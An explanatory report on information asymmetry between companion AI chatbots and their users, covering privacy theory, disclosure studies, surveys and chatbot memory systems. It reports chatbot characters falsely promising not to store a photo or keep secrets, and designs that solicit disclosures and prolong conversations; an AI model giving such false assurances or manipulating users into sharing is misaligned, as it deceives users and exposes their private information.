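# Information asymmetry between companion AIs and the people who confide in them

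## What does a companion AI know about its user that the user does not know about it?

A companion AI is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika, for example, gives each user a long-term friend or partner to talk to. On Character.AI, users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to chat with, as Giella (2026) explained in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) wrote that a companion brings the same character and a memory of the user to the next conversation, whereas a general assistant's session closes after it answers.

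ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot began as tools for writing, coding and looking things up. But they reply fluently and patiently at any hour, they can now carry details from one chat into another, and some people started telling them things they would otherwise tell a friend. People responded emotionally to software even in the 1960s, when they used ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their typed sentences back into questions. An assistant that someone regularly confides in is a companion AI too, whatever its maker intended. However, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, many of whom were more guarded with general assistants. One thought of ChatGPT as a very intelligent box to put information into.

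In February 2026, about half of US adults used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. About a quarter used Gemini, and roughly one in ten or fewer used Claude or Character.AI. Most people wanted facts or help with work. Ten percent of adults, roughly 27 million people, used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% used one for companionship, according to a chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support this way (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

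The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app had reached one billion monthly users worldwide by June 2026 (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). In a lawsuit against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said that service had over 20 million monthly users. A market estimate and a figure in a complaint are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that much of the world's confiding in AI probably happens on general assistants, even if only a small fraction of their users confide in them.

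### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows much more than the other about facts that matter to both. One kind is hidden information, which one side knows and the other cannot check, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing. Another is hidden action, which is conduct the other side cannot observe, as when a mechanic bills for a new part and the car's owner cannot tell whether it was installed.

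Information asymmetry does little damage if both parties want the same thing. A mechanic who cared about the car and earned the same whatever work was done could safely leave its owner ignorant. The asymmetry becomes a problem when a person (the "principal", in economics) relies on somebody else (the "agent") whose interests differ, because the agent can choose whichever action suits the agent best among those that look the same to the principal.

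In principal-agent terms, someone who confides in a companion AI is the principal, and the agent is the operator, the company that runs the chatbot and holds its records. The user starts out knowing more about their own life than anyone else does, much as the insurance customer in the usual textbook case knows her own health while the insurer has to guess. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "epistemic privilege" for this advantage. Unlike the insurance customer, the user gives it away message by message and learns nothing comparable about the operator in return.

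### Four gaps

Denise, an invented user, is 46 and does payroll for a school district. In January, a week after her husband moves out, she installs a companion app and sets up a character she names Sam. By March she has told Sam that she drinks most of a bottle of wine most nights, and that she is hiding it because a custody hearing is coming up. In June she mentions that she owes $19,000 on two credit cards, which she has told nobody else. Sam asks, without prompting, how the hearing went.

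Denise can see the chat window and perhaps a page of saved notes, but she does not know whether the operator keeps her deleted messages or what else it stores with her words. Real users have to guess. One of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed worried about sharing photos of their face but felt safe sharing any text, because they thought text could not really be traced back to them. Another assumed that the company keeps a copy of whatever a user deletes. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Its archive covers more than 21 million US accounts and links each chat to the user's profile and metadata, including the IP address, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The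 interviewee who felt safe sharing text was talking about Replika, whose records may look different, but it would be a mistake to trust Character.AI in the same way.

The asymmetry also includes inferred attributes, which are personal details that the user never stated and the system worked out. Denise has never said that she is depressed or that she may miss a card payment, but the system could guess both from six months of her late-night messages. The Character.AI records include risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. Such a score is also an inference, and a user who has never seen it cannot correct it if it is wrong.

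The operator's use of what Denise says is a hidden action. The operator could feed her sentence about the wine into Sam's next reply, a training set, a safety review or an advertising profile, and her screen would look the same in every case.

The last gap is that users don't know whose interests the replies serve. Suppose Denise writes late one night that she can't sleep, and the system could give either of two equally kind answers. The first tells her to go to bed and ring her sister in the morning. The second asks her to say more about her marriage, which keeps her talking for another fifty minutes. If the operator earns more when people stay longer, and tunes the system accordingly, the system will tend to give the second. Denise sees neither the alternative nor the measure that ranked it lower, so she can't tell whether the long talk was what she needed.

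Register and colleagues argue, citing a good deal of research, that companies have an incentive to make chatbots humanlike because that raises engagement. This incentive is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish how often operators shape replies this way, or that any particular operator does.

### The character and the operator

Denise thinks of herself as talking to Sam, but Sam has only the information that the operator's system supplies, and the operator keeps the transcript. Chiu and Foote describe the difference with two terms from earlier work on social media. Horizontal privacy concerns what passes between the user and the conversational partner, here the character, while vertical privacy concerns what passes between the user and the institution behind the partner. These are separate on a social network, because a friend who reads a post is not an employee of the platform.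 With a companion AI, the operator creates and runs the partner, so anything the user tells the partner is also disclosed to the operator.

The users interviewed tended to trust the character but distrust the company behind it. Many withheld names, photos or identity numbers from the company while telling the character about their health, relationships and families. One was content for the companion to share their conversations with whatever "tech family" she felt comfortable with, as though the company's data policy were the character's own choice. The sample was small, with participants aged 18 to 44 and recruited partly from a Replika forum, so the interviews show how some users reason but not how common each view is.

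Character.AI's bankruptcy makes the distinction easy to see. When the company filed in October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy practices were unchanged and that they could still delete their accounts or export their data. On December 2 it named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user information moves with the platform so that people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, although no under-18 accounts transfer. The court has not yet approved the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. If the court approves it, an adult user could open the app in January and find the same character and chat history, but a company they may never have heard of would hold that history.

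### A friend, a therapist and a companion AI

People had confidants long before chatbots, and those confidants also know things, forget things and sometimes talk.

| | Friend | Therapist | Companion AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Confides in return | Says little about private life, but has a name, training and a license that a patient can check | The character may offer an invented past; the operator discloses little about its own conduct |
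| Forgetting | Forgets a lot and blurs the rest | Forgets, but keeps notes | The character may lose track; the operator's records last as long as the operator keeps them |
| Duties | Social: betrayal can end the friendship | Professional confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger | The operator's own policies, plus whatever general law applies |
| Outside access | Gossip among people who know the user | Narrow, under confidentiality rules | The operator, and anyone to whom it gives or sells access |

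In some ways the chatbot is a safer confidant than a friend. Denise's best friend knows her sister and could let the debt slip at a birthday party, which Sam cannot do. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees made this point about Replika, and it seems right for horizontal privacy, meaning privacy from other people.

Therapy is the more instructive comparison because it is lopsided too. A patient may talk about her marriage for two years without finding out whether her therapist is married, and few people would call that an abuse. So the objection to companion AIs can't be just that one side knows more. A therapy patient does know that her therapist, who is bound by professional duties, will keep her secrets unless she poses a significant danger to herself or others. Denise doesn't know what rule her companion AI follows. Register and colleagues point out that an AI therapist might report danger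 more or less readily than a human would, and that patients may have a hard time judging which.

Chiu and Foote argue that a machine's persistent memory stops people from renegotiating what they have shared, as they can with a friend whose memory fades. Yet several of their interviewees worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would keep too much. Both concerns make sense because users have little say over how long the record lasts.

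### Three accounts of privacy

Philosophers disagree about what privacy is, and the definition we choose affects what, if anything, has gone wrong when Denise talks to Sam. Register and colleagues use three accounts of privacy and treat them as complementary.

On the access account, people have privacy to the extent that others do not access their personal information, so even willing disclosure reduces it. Access is weak when a system merely acquires the information, and strong when some subject perceives or understands it. A log that nobody reads involves only weak access, but that can still hurt the user, for instance if an algorithm uses the information to reject a mortgage application. Whether a chatbot could have strong access depends on what strong access requires. Some philosophers think that understanding the meaning of the information is enough, and on that view chatbots may qualify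 fairly soon. Another view requires conscious experience, which chatbots are perhaps less likely to have. If chatbots meet neither standard and the operator really does seal off the records, the user gets what has been called "accessless" care, which no human therapist can offer because a therapist is there to judge what the user says.

According to the control account, privacy is a person's control over who gets her information and what they do with it. Denise had that control when she decided to mention the wine, though she had less if the app's design manipulated her into telling. Either way, she has little control afterwards, and if the operator has trained a model on her chats, removing what the model learned from them is technically hard.

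The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that an information flow respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Five parameters describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the receiver, the type of information and the rule for passing it on. Suppose Denise tells her doctor about the wine and the doctor refers her to an addiction clinic. The doctor sends health information about Denise to the clinic under the rule of medical confidentiality, which allows referral for treatment, so the flow respects her privacy. Suppose instead that she tells Sam, and the operator passes the same fact to a wine-delivery company that wants to advertise to her. The sender is now the operator and the receiver is an advertiser. Denise assumed the rule she would apply to a friend, but the operator applies a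 privacy policy that she tapped through in January.

The theory is hard to apply here because it takes its standard from established settings with defined roles, and a companion chat is not clearly friendship, therapy or entertainment software. Nissenbaum's method does include a further step, which is to judge whether an information flow that breaks the norms still serves the purposes of the setting and wider social values. Alerting a crisis service when Denise seems in danger might pass that test, but it is hard to see how the wine advertisement could.

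All three accounts address storage, inference and onward use more fully than whose interests the replies serve. Sam's operator could keep every word on its own servers, never show it to an employee or sell it, and still tune that 11:40 reply to keep Denise typing. An access theorist would find only weak access, unless Sam itself counts as a subject, and a defender of contextual integrity would find no new receiver. The control account comes closest to addressing this use, since Register and colleagues take control to cover how others use information as well as where it goes, but Denise can hardly control a use she cannot see.

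## Why do people tell chatbots things they keep from other people?

By June, Denise has told only Sam, her companion AI, about her credit card debt. Her sister would worry, and her lawyer would want to talk about what the debt means for custody. Telling Sam seems to have no such consequences.

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how relationships develop, says people weigh the risks of self-disclosure against its rewards, starting with safe topics and revealing more as trust grows. In a well-known exception, people sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they have never told a friend, because they don't expect to meet the stranger again. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) applies this exception to chatbots.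 A companion AI can feel as familiar as an old friend but, like the stranger, has no contact with anybody the user knows.

### No judgment and no consequences

One companion-app user whom Chiu and Foote interviewed found it easier to tell Replika things "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". The user calls Replika "she" but takes comfort in the fact that no person is there.

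In a 2014 experiment, Lucas and colleagues had participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer ran it and others that a human operator did. Participants who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites the experiment as evidence that people share more with machine-operated agents, but the difference came from who participants thought was in control.

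Some people who confide in chatbots seem less afraid of being judged than of what a listener would do next. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) asked people who tell AI things they keep from others to describe those things. One respondent cries to a chatbot instead of bothering a husband, friends and family. Another, who has bipolar II disorder, talks to it about considering suicide but doesn't tell relatives, who would worry, or a therapist, who might insist on inpatient treatment.

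It also matters whether confiding in a machine does any good. In a 2018 experiment with 98 people, Ho, Hancock and Miner asked some to talk about their feelings and others to stick to facts. They told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a trained person typed the replies in every conversation. Talking about feelings helped more than sticking to facts, and it helped equally whether people thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. *Replika in the Metaverse* relays this as a result about people who disclosed to chatbots, but no chatbot took part. The experiment shows that believing the listener is a machine doesn't reduce the benefit. It didn't test whether a real chatbot could reply as well as the trained person, and in 2018 chatbots mostly couldn't. Current models come much closer, so the finding is probably more relevant now than when it appeared.

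### Open at any hour

Researchers at Leiden University surveyed 4,600 people in several European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. *AI as a listening ear* (Leiden University, 2026) attributes part of the appeal to availability, since someone struggling in the middle of the night can't call a therapist but can message a chatbot, often for free. Young people give the same reason for using AI in general. In an Austrian survey of 500 people aged 11 to 17 (Better Internet for Kids, 2026), 59% said they used it because it responds at any time.

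Denise feels worst after eleven at night, when her sister is asleep. If she had to wait until morning to confide in someone, she might decide not to, as people often do. With a chatbot she doesn't have to wait, and that may lead people to confess things they would otherwise never say. This is a guess, because the surveys record only the reasons people give, not how much less they would say to a chatbot that was unavailable late at night.

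### Human-like cues

Designers give companions names, faces, moods and a casual way of talking. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees said that friendliness and attentiveness lowered their guard, and one found it easy to overshare, "especially by mistake". Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults who had been romantically involved with an AI for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, and only one had set out to date one. One of the others first asked ChatGPT for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually held a wedding ceremony with it. Another had gone to ChatGPT for help with a legal case.

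If people talk freely because no human is present, however, a more human-looking machine could make them talk less. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, offers some evidence of this. In one counseling study it describes, people disclosed less when the chatbot's interface had a visual cue, especially if the chatbot also had an introverted personality. Perhaps a face makes people feel watched again. The review lists gender and personality among the other features that mattered. People don't strictly need human-like cues to confide either, since *Personally speaking* found strong evidence that they disclose personal matters even to a system built for practical tasks.

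### When the chatbot confides first

People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and designers can write invented confidences for a chatbot. In 2020, Lee and colleagues had 47 people chat with one of three versions of a chatbot over three weeks. One version never talked about itself, another disclosed a little, and the third described deeper feelings and experiences before asking sensitive questions. People who talked with the third version gave deeper answers throughout the three weeks. They also came to feel closer to the chatbot and to enjoy the conversations more.

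Students tend to answer questions about their worries in a word or two. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo compared two chatbots that differed only in whether the chatbot first shared worries of its own. Students named their sources of stress more concretely to the chatbot that shared worries. The stress levels assessed from its conversations also agreed more closely with those from a standard questionnaire (0.94, against 0.86 for the other chatbot).

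The effect isn't reliable. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews this literature and finds mixed results, including a study in which even deep disclosures by a chatbot did not create intimacy. But the effect also appears outside the laboratory. One man in the study by Ma and colleagues spent his early conversations asking his AI partner about herself and her mind. In return for the details she generated, he told her his real first name, his age and the country he lived in.

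### Being remembered

Chiu and Foote's interviewees said they told their companions more as the weeks went by. They felt heard when a companion brought up earlier conversations, and some told it more than they had intended. They also confided in the companion because the more they told it, the better its later conversations and support became. All 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed said their boundaries loosened as the relationship deepened.

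These accounts come from people who kept using their chatbots, and people who like to confide may be more likely to do that. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They recruited 127 Americans online for two chats about a day apart, each typically lasting three or four minutes. The chatbot told 63 of them that it was a friendly stranger and would remember nothing. It told the other 64 that it was a friendly companion that would remember what they said and get to know them, and it displayed their first chat above the second. In one chat it asked about loneliness and lost relationships, and in the other it asked about books, music, sport and cooking. Half the participants got the emotional questions first.

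People who talked about loneliness first were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale). Among those who talked about hobbies first and got the emotional questions the next day, comfort did not differ significantly between the two. But this group enjoyed the emotional session more with the companion (5.7 against 4.8) and was keener to keep using it.

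Neither chatbot had any history to draw on in the first session, so the difference in comfort came from how each introduced itself. A promise to remember seems to put people off when a chatbot they have just met asks about their loneliness, but to appeal to them when the conversation starts with harmless topics. An operator that wanted people to open up could have its chatbot ask about books and music first.

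People who feel more comfortable do not necessarily disclose more, though. Participants reported being about equally honest with both chatbots. Their answers to the emotional questions averaged 86 words with the stranger and 73 with the companion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also created a small information asymmetry. The stranger told people it would not remember what they shared, but the researchers logged every message in both groups for debugging and word counts. They did not inspect the content, but participants had no way to check what happened to their messages.

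### How many people do this?

In May 2026, Elon University surveyed 1,000 American "AI companion users" with help from the polling firm YouGov, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. The label is broad, since it includes anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves in the past six months, and Elon University estimates that it covers 27% of adult internet users. This means roughly one in ten adult internet users had told AI things they would not tell other people, which is close to the share of adults that Pew Research Center found using chatbots for emotional support.

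DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that 32% of AI users, and 43% of parents who use AI, had told a chatbot something they withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo advertises its own chat service as private, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about other services. The threshold is also low, since telling a chatbot one thing kept from one colleague counts. The secrets in Elon's written answers range from suicidal thoughts to how to stop a landlord finding out about wipes flushed down the toilet.

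In a Dutch survey of around 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, 23% of AI users said they sometimes tell a chatbot more than they tell the person closest to them. The figure comes from *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* by SOMI, a campaigning foundation that is challenging Snap over its chatbot. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reports that the South Korean recruitment firm Catch asked 1,110 Generation Z job seekers whom they turn to first with a worry. Friends came first (31%) and generative AI second (26%), ahead of family (18%) and romantic partners (13%). Only 4% named a professional counselor.

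Many young Europeans find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a psychologist, though friends and parents are still easier to talk to. France's privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents and 37% for psychologists.

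### Are users naive?

People may wrongly think that what they tell a chatbot stays private. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats. One respondent to Elon's survey had told an AI about embarrassing things from childhood but wouldn't repeat them in the survey, "because people are going to read this". DuckDuckGo points out that employees of AI companies can read chats too.

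But users also take steps to protect themselves. Four of Chiu and Foote's fifteen interviewees gave false names, and one used a separate email address. Among the people in romantic relationships with an AI, one hid her location with a VPN and another ran her AI partner on her own equipment to keep the chats there. Some mixed true and invented details about themselves. They also used pseudonyms for friends and relatives or masked those people's faces in photos. Many cared more about other people's privacy than their own.

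Chiu and Foote explain this behavior with Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory. In this theory, people see private information as something they own and make rules about who may have it. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner who is expected to follow those rules. If Denise told a friend about a debt and the friend mentioned it to Denise's sister, Denise would be hurt. She and the friend would argue, then agree on what the friend may repeat in future. Petronio calls such a breakdown turbulence, and people recover from it by renegotiating the rules.

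Sam can't take part in this. In what Chiu and Foote call "simulated co-ownership", the user treats the character as sharing responsibility for the secret, but the character cannot keep an agreement, and the operator alone sets the real terms. Some users still take the rules very seriously. One woman cried with guilt because she had posted intimate chats online without asking her AI partner's permission. She deleted the posts before she confessed to him.

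Nearly all of the protective measures work when users are telling the companion something. Afterwards, users have little information about what happens to what they said, and they know it. One interviewee felt in control of what to say to the companion but added, "beyond that, I don't think you have much control". *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, by Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues, reports that its first author asked Replika's operator, Luka, for a copy of his personal data on March 28 and still hadn't received it by August 10. A false name gives little protection against Luka, which also collects email addresses, payment information and IP addresses. It works better against an outsider who sees the transcript.

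So "naive" describes what users know about the operator's records better than how they decide what to say. Many are careful about the part of the exchange they can see but resigned or badly informed about the rest.

This also helps explain an old puzzle in privacy research: people say they are worried about privacy but disclose anyway. Among US adults, 71% think that more use of AI will make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). In Elon's survey, 73% said they are open and honest with AI, but only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their chats are private. So at least 42% of the people surveyed say they are honest with a system whose privacy they don't strongly trust.

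People can confide in a companion AI and still sincerely worry about privacy, because they can't have the conversation without giving up the privacy. A woman in the romance study said that she could have privacy and not talk to her AI partner, or talk to her and have no privacy, and that she would choose her partner "every single day". Her disclosures show how much she values the relationship, but not that she is happy for the operator to have the transcript. She might well choose the same partner with better privacy if someone offered it. What people say about their worries is also a poor guide to how much they will hold back.

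People also don't always describe their own use accurately. *你会和AI掏心掏肺吗？* (刘, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also shared their chat histories. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but more than half used words like "friend" or "partner" for the chatbot, and over 80% of the chat histories included attempts to get emotional or social support. These findings don't quite conflict, since someone can come mainly for entertainment and still ask for comfort, but they suggest that surveys about motives undercount confiding.

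### Volunteering a secret and being asked for one

People willingly share much of what they tell chatbots, and doing so often helps. About half of Elon's respondents said talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. One wrote about telling it of the pain of miscarriages, and another about dealing with hair loss more or less alone until the chatbot suggested steps to take. The Stanford study found lower well-being among people who disclosed more, but people who are already unhappy may have more to confide.

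Other disclosures are prompted by the chatbot's design. Piispanen and colleagues note that Replika starts conversations unprompted and encourages users to talk about themselves and rate its replies so that it can adapt to them. In Elon's survey, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. The operator decides when such prompts appear and what they are about, although users still choose whether to answer.

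The clearest case of solicitation comes from interviews by Ma and colleagues. A young woman in China, whose partner was a character on ChatGPT, wanted to send him a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. The character told her not to worry and said, "I won't store it". She then sent one of herself by the sea in a new dress. The character couldn't control what OpenAI stored, so its assurance was worthless whatever happened to the photo. Characters on Character.AI have also made false promises of confidentiality. But chatbots can also discourage people from sharing. A man who used Character.AI stopped sending pictures of his face because the chatbot kept telling him he couldn't attach a real person.

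Asking people to disclose things isn't wrong in itself. Doctors and therapists do it routinely, and a chatbot that gets a student to say what is worrying her may be helping her, even if it offered invented worries first. A fair test is whether the user would still have answered if she had known why the chatbot asked and where her answer would go. The photo fails that test because the woman sent it relying on a promise the character couldn't keep.

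Denise's case is harder. Suppose she brought up the credit cards because Sam had asked how the custody hearing went, and she was glad somebody had. If she learned that the operator added follow-up questions because users with a bad week ahead said they wanted them, she would probably tell Sam again. But she might have kept the cards to herself if she had known that the operator added such questions because asking about court dates brings people back to the app.

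## What does the system store and infer, and how much of it can the user see?

Denise told Sam about the wine in March. If Sam brings it up in September, the operator's software must have stored it, because chatting doesn't change the language model behind Sam. An operator can train a later model on old chats, but that would be a slow and unreliable way to recall one detail about Denise. Whenever she sends a message, the software assembles a prompt, which is a block of text containing instructions for playing Sam, the recent conversation and the new message. The model generates its reply from that text. Long-term memory is information that the software stores outside the model and adds to later prompts.

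### From one message to a later conversation

Suppose Sam's operator copied the kind of memory that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in 2024. While generating a sympathetic reply about the wine, the model can also save a short note, such as "User drinks most evenings and has a custody hearing coming up", in a separate store. Weeks later, Denise starts a new chat and mentions that she is sleeping badly. The software adds her saved notes to the prompt, which she doesn't see, and Sam asks whether she has been drinking before bed.

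Saved notes miss a lot, since the system can only reuse what it wrote down at the time. Chat-history recall gets around this by searching the old transcripts for passages relevant to the new message and adding them to the prompt. A common method is to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages closest in meaning to the new message. This could bring up Denise's $19,000 debt when she asks about renting an apartment, even if the system never saved a note about the debt.

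OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes another method, in which a background process goes through many of a user's chats and keeps rewriting a description of the user. After a trip, for example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore". ChatGPT has used this method in some form since April 2025, and it became the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. Users see a summary of the description on a settings page, where they can correct it or list topics for ChatGPT to avoid.

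OpenAI says on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A hidden profile is any description or score that a system keeps about a user without displaying it. The part of ChatGPT's description that the summary omits is one example, and Character.AI's risk scores for flagged users are another. Even when a user turns memory off, OpenAI still allows limited use of their context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

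### On by default

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika all have memory on unless the user turns it off, according to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of those five products. The audit did not cover Character.AI.

In April 2026, Google dropped wording that had excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from personalization based on past chats, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' terms. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that the feature is on by default in the UK. Gemini can also draw on a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history, but only if the user connects those services. Google offered this option to adult subscribers in the US in March.

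Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory in August 2026. Claude now saves topics during a chat, and users can read, edit or delete each one in a list of short files, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude leaves out sensitive topics unless the user opts in. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* gives health, politics and gender identity as examples. This default protects people who mention an illness in passing, but someone who confides in Claude about her depression may have to explain it again each time or agree to have it on file. Claude can also retrieve old information by searching past chats. Anthropic enables this by default, and each search is visible in the conversation when it happens.

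Removing a fact usually takes several steps. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first mentioned the fact, then check files and connected apps for other copies. Google likewise tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes a fact come up less often but doesn't delete its source. If Denise used an option like this for the custody hearing, Sam would seem to have forgotten it, but the operator would still have her original messages.

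### What ChatGPT wrote down

Few people outside the companies have seen what these systems save about real users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these records through data donation, in which users request their own records from a company and give them to researchers. The 80 participants were regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, and nearly three-quarters were men. Fifteen had no saved memories, and the other 65 had 2,050 in total.

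Users had asked for very few of these entries. The researchers searched the message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that", and found them in only 84 cases, or 4%. They concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request. Keyword matching can miss requests phrased in unusual words, so the true share may be somewhat below 96%, but the search would have to have missed many requests to change the overall finding.

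OpenAI has described saved memories inconsistently. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but OpenAI's main help page on memory says that ChatGPT may also save details as useful context. Someone who read only the narrower definition would expect about 84 notes in this sample instead of 2,050.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what the notes contained. It found personal data, as European data protection law defines it, in 28% of them, and data from the law's special categories, such as health, religion and political opinions, in 7%. Health was the most common of these categories, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. At the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless users asked.

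These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 notes, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators about personal data only 74% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. If about a quarter of the labels are in dispute, the real share could be well above or below 28%. It seems safe to say that ChatGPT saved some sensitive facts, since health details are easy to recognize, but the exact number is unclear.

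The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement. GPT-4o found such content in 52% of the notes, but most of it was less intimate than the label suggests, because the category includes preferences and goals. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes recorded a desire of some kind, such as a wish for better self-control. Only 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes, recorded emotions, though some of these were very personal. One described the user feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another described a fear of failure in career decisions.

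Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. But this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. Most common words will appear somewhere in a long history, whether or not the memory is true. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

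A separate accuracy check used GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the user's history. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though the support for some of that 9% may have been in uploaded files it couldn't see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, a harmless guess that is probably right. Still, 9% of 2,050 notes is about 185, or nearly three doubtful ones for each person who had any.

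### Health in chats and in memory

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated part of this work on a larger and very different group. They analyzed 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with 7,051 memory entries from 766 of them. After searching for requests to save something, in several languages and allowing for typos, they found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of the entries without being asked. Two teams got nearly the same result in different countries, so the finding looks solid for the version of memory they studied.

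A language model labeled 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries as containing personal health information. But 62% of those memory entries were details such as a person's age, gender or occupation, which the model counted as health information when they seemed to give context to a medical question. Without them, the share falls to about 16% of all memory entries, so the original figures don't show that memory concentrates medical facts. The same model rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk, which must include more than half of those it had labeled as health-related.

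Zaman and Hoque's numbers don't support their claim that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic details. High-risk material made up 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memories. Symptoms appeared in about 3.4% of conversations but only 1.8% of memories.

A detail can change when the system saves it. A question about a cough that has lasted a few days can become a note that the user has a persistent cough, and the note stays after the cough has gone. One saved entry, published with details altered to protect the donor, combined a person's age, line of work and treatment for severe depression. Someone reading the original chats would have to piece these facts together, but the entry puts them in one sentence. If Denise mentioned her drinking in the worst month of her separation, the note "drinks heavily" would be a very different record from her message.

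Users don't always learn that a note exists. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it did not always display a message when it updated its memory. By September 2026, OpenAI showed users the summary by default instead of the list of individual notes, though they could switch back. As far as the researchers could tell, the data that users can export no longer contained the notes. If so, nobody can repeat these two studies on the current system using data donation alone.

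### Stored facts that the memory page leaves out

Donated records contain only what a company hands over, so researchers can't use them to find what it leaves out. To get around this, Jarin and colleagues invented two users with 83 personal facts each, ranging from diet and employer to income, surgery and drug use. Because they had written every fact themselves, they could check each one against what the products revealed. They chose rare values so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a lucky guess.

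In June and July 2026, software typed conversations for these two people into free accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika. Most of the comparisons below come from ordinary chats, in which the invented user mentioned personal facts while getting help with a task and never asked the product to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left saved memory on. To look for the facts, they read the memory page where there was one, asked the chatbot what it remembered about the user, and asked about each fact by name.

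The table gives the share of the 83 facts that turned up under each method at least once.

| | Any of the three | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Average | 49% | 21% | 23% | 42% |

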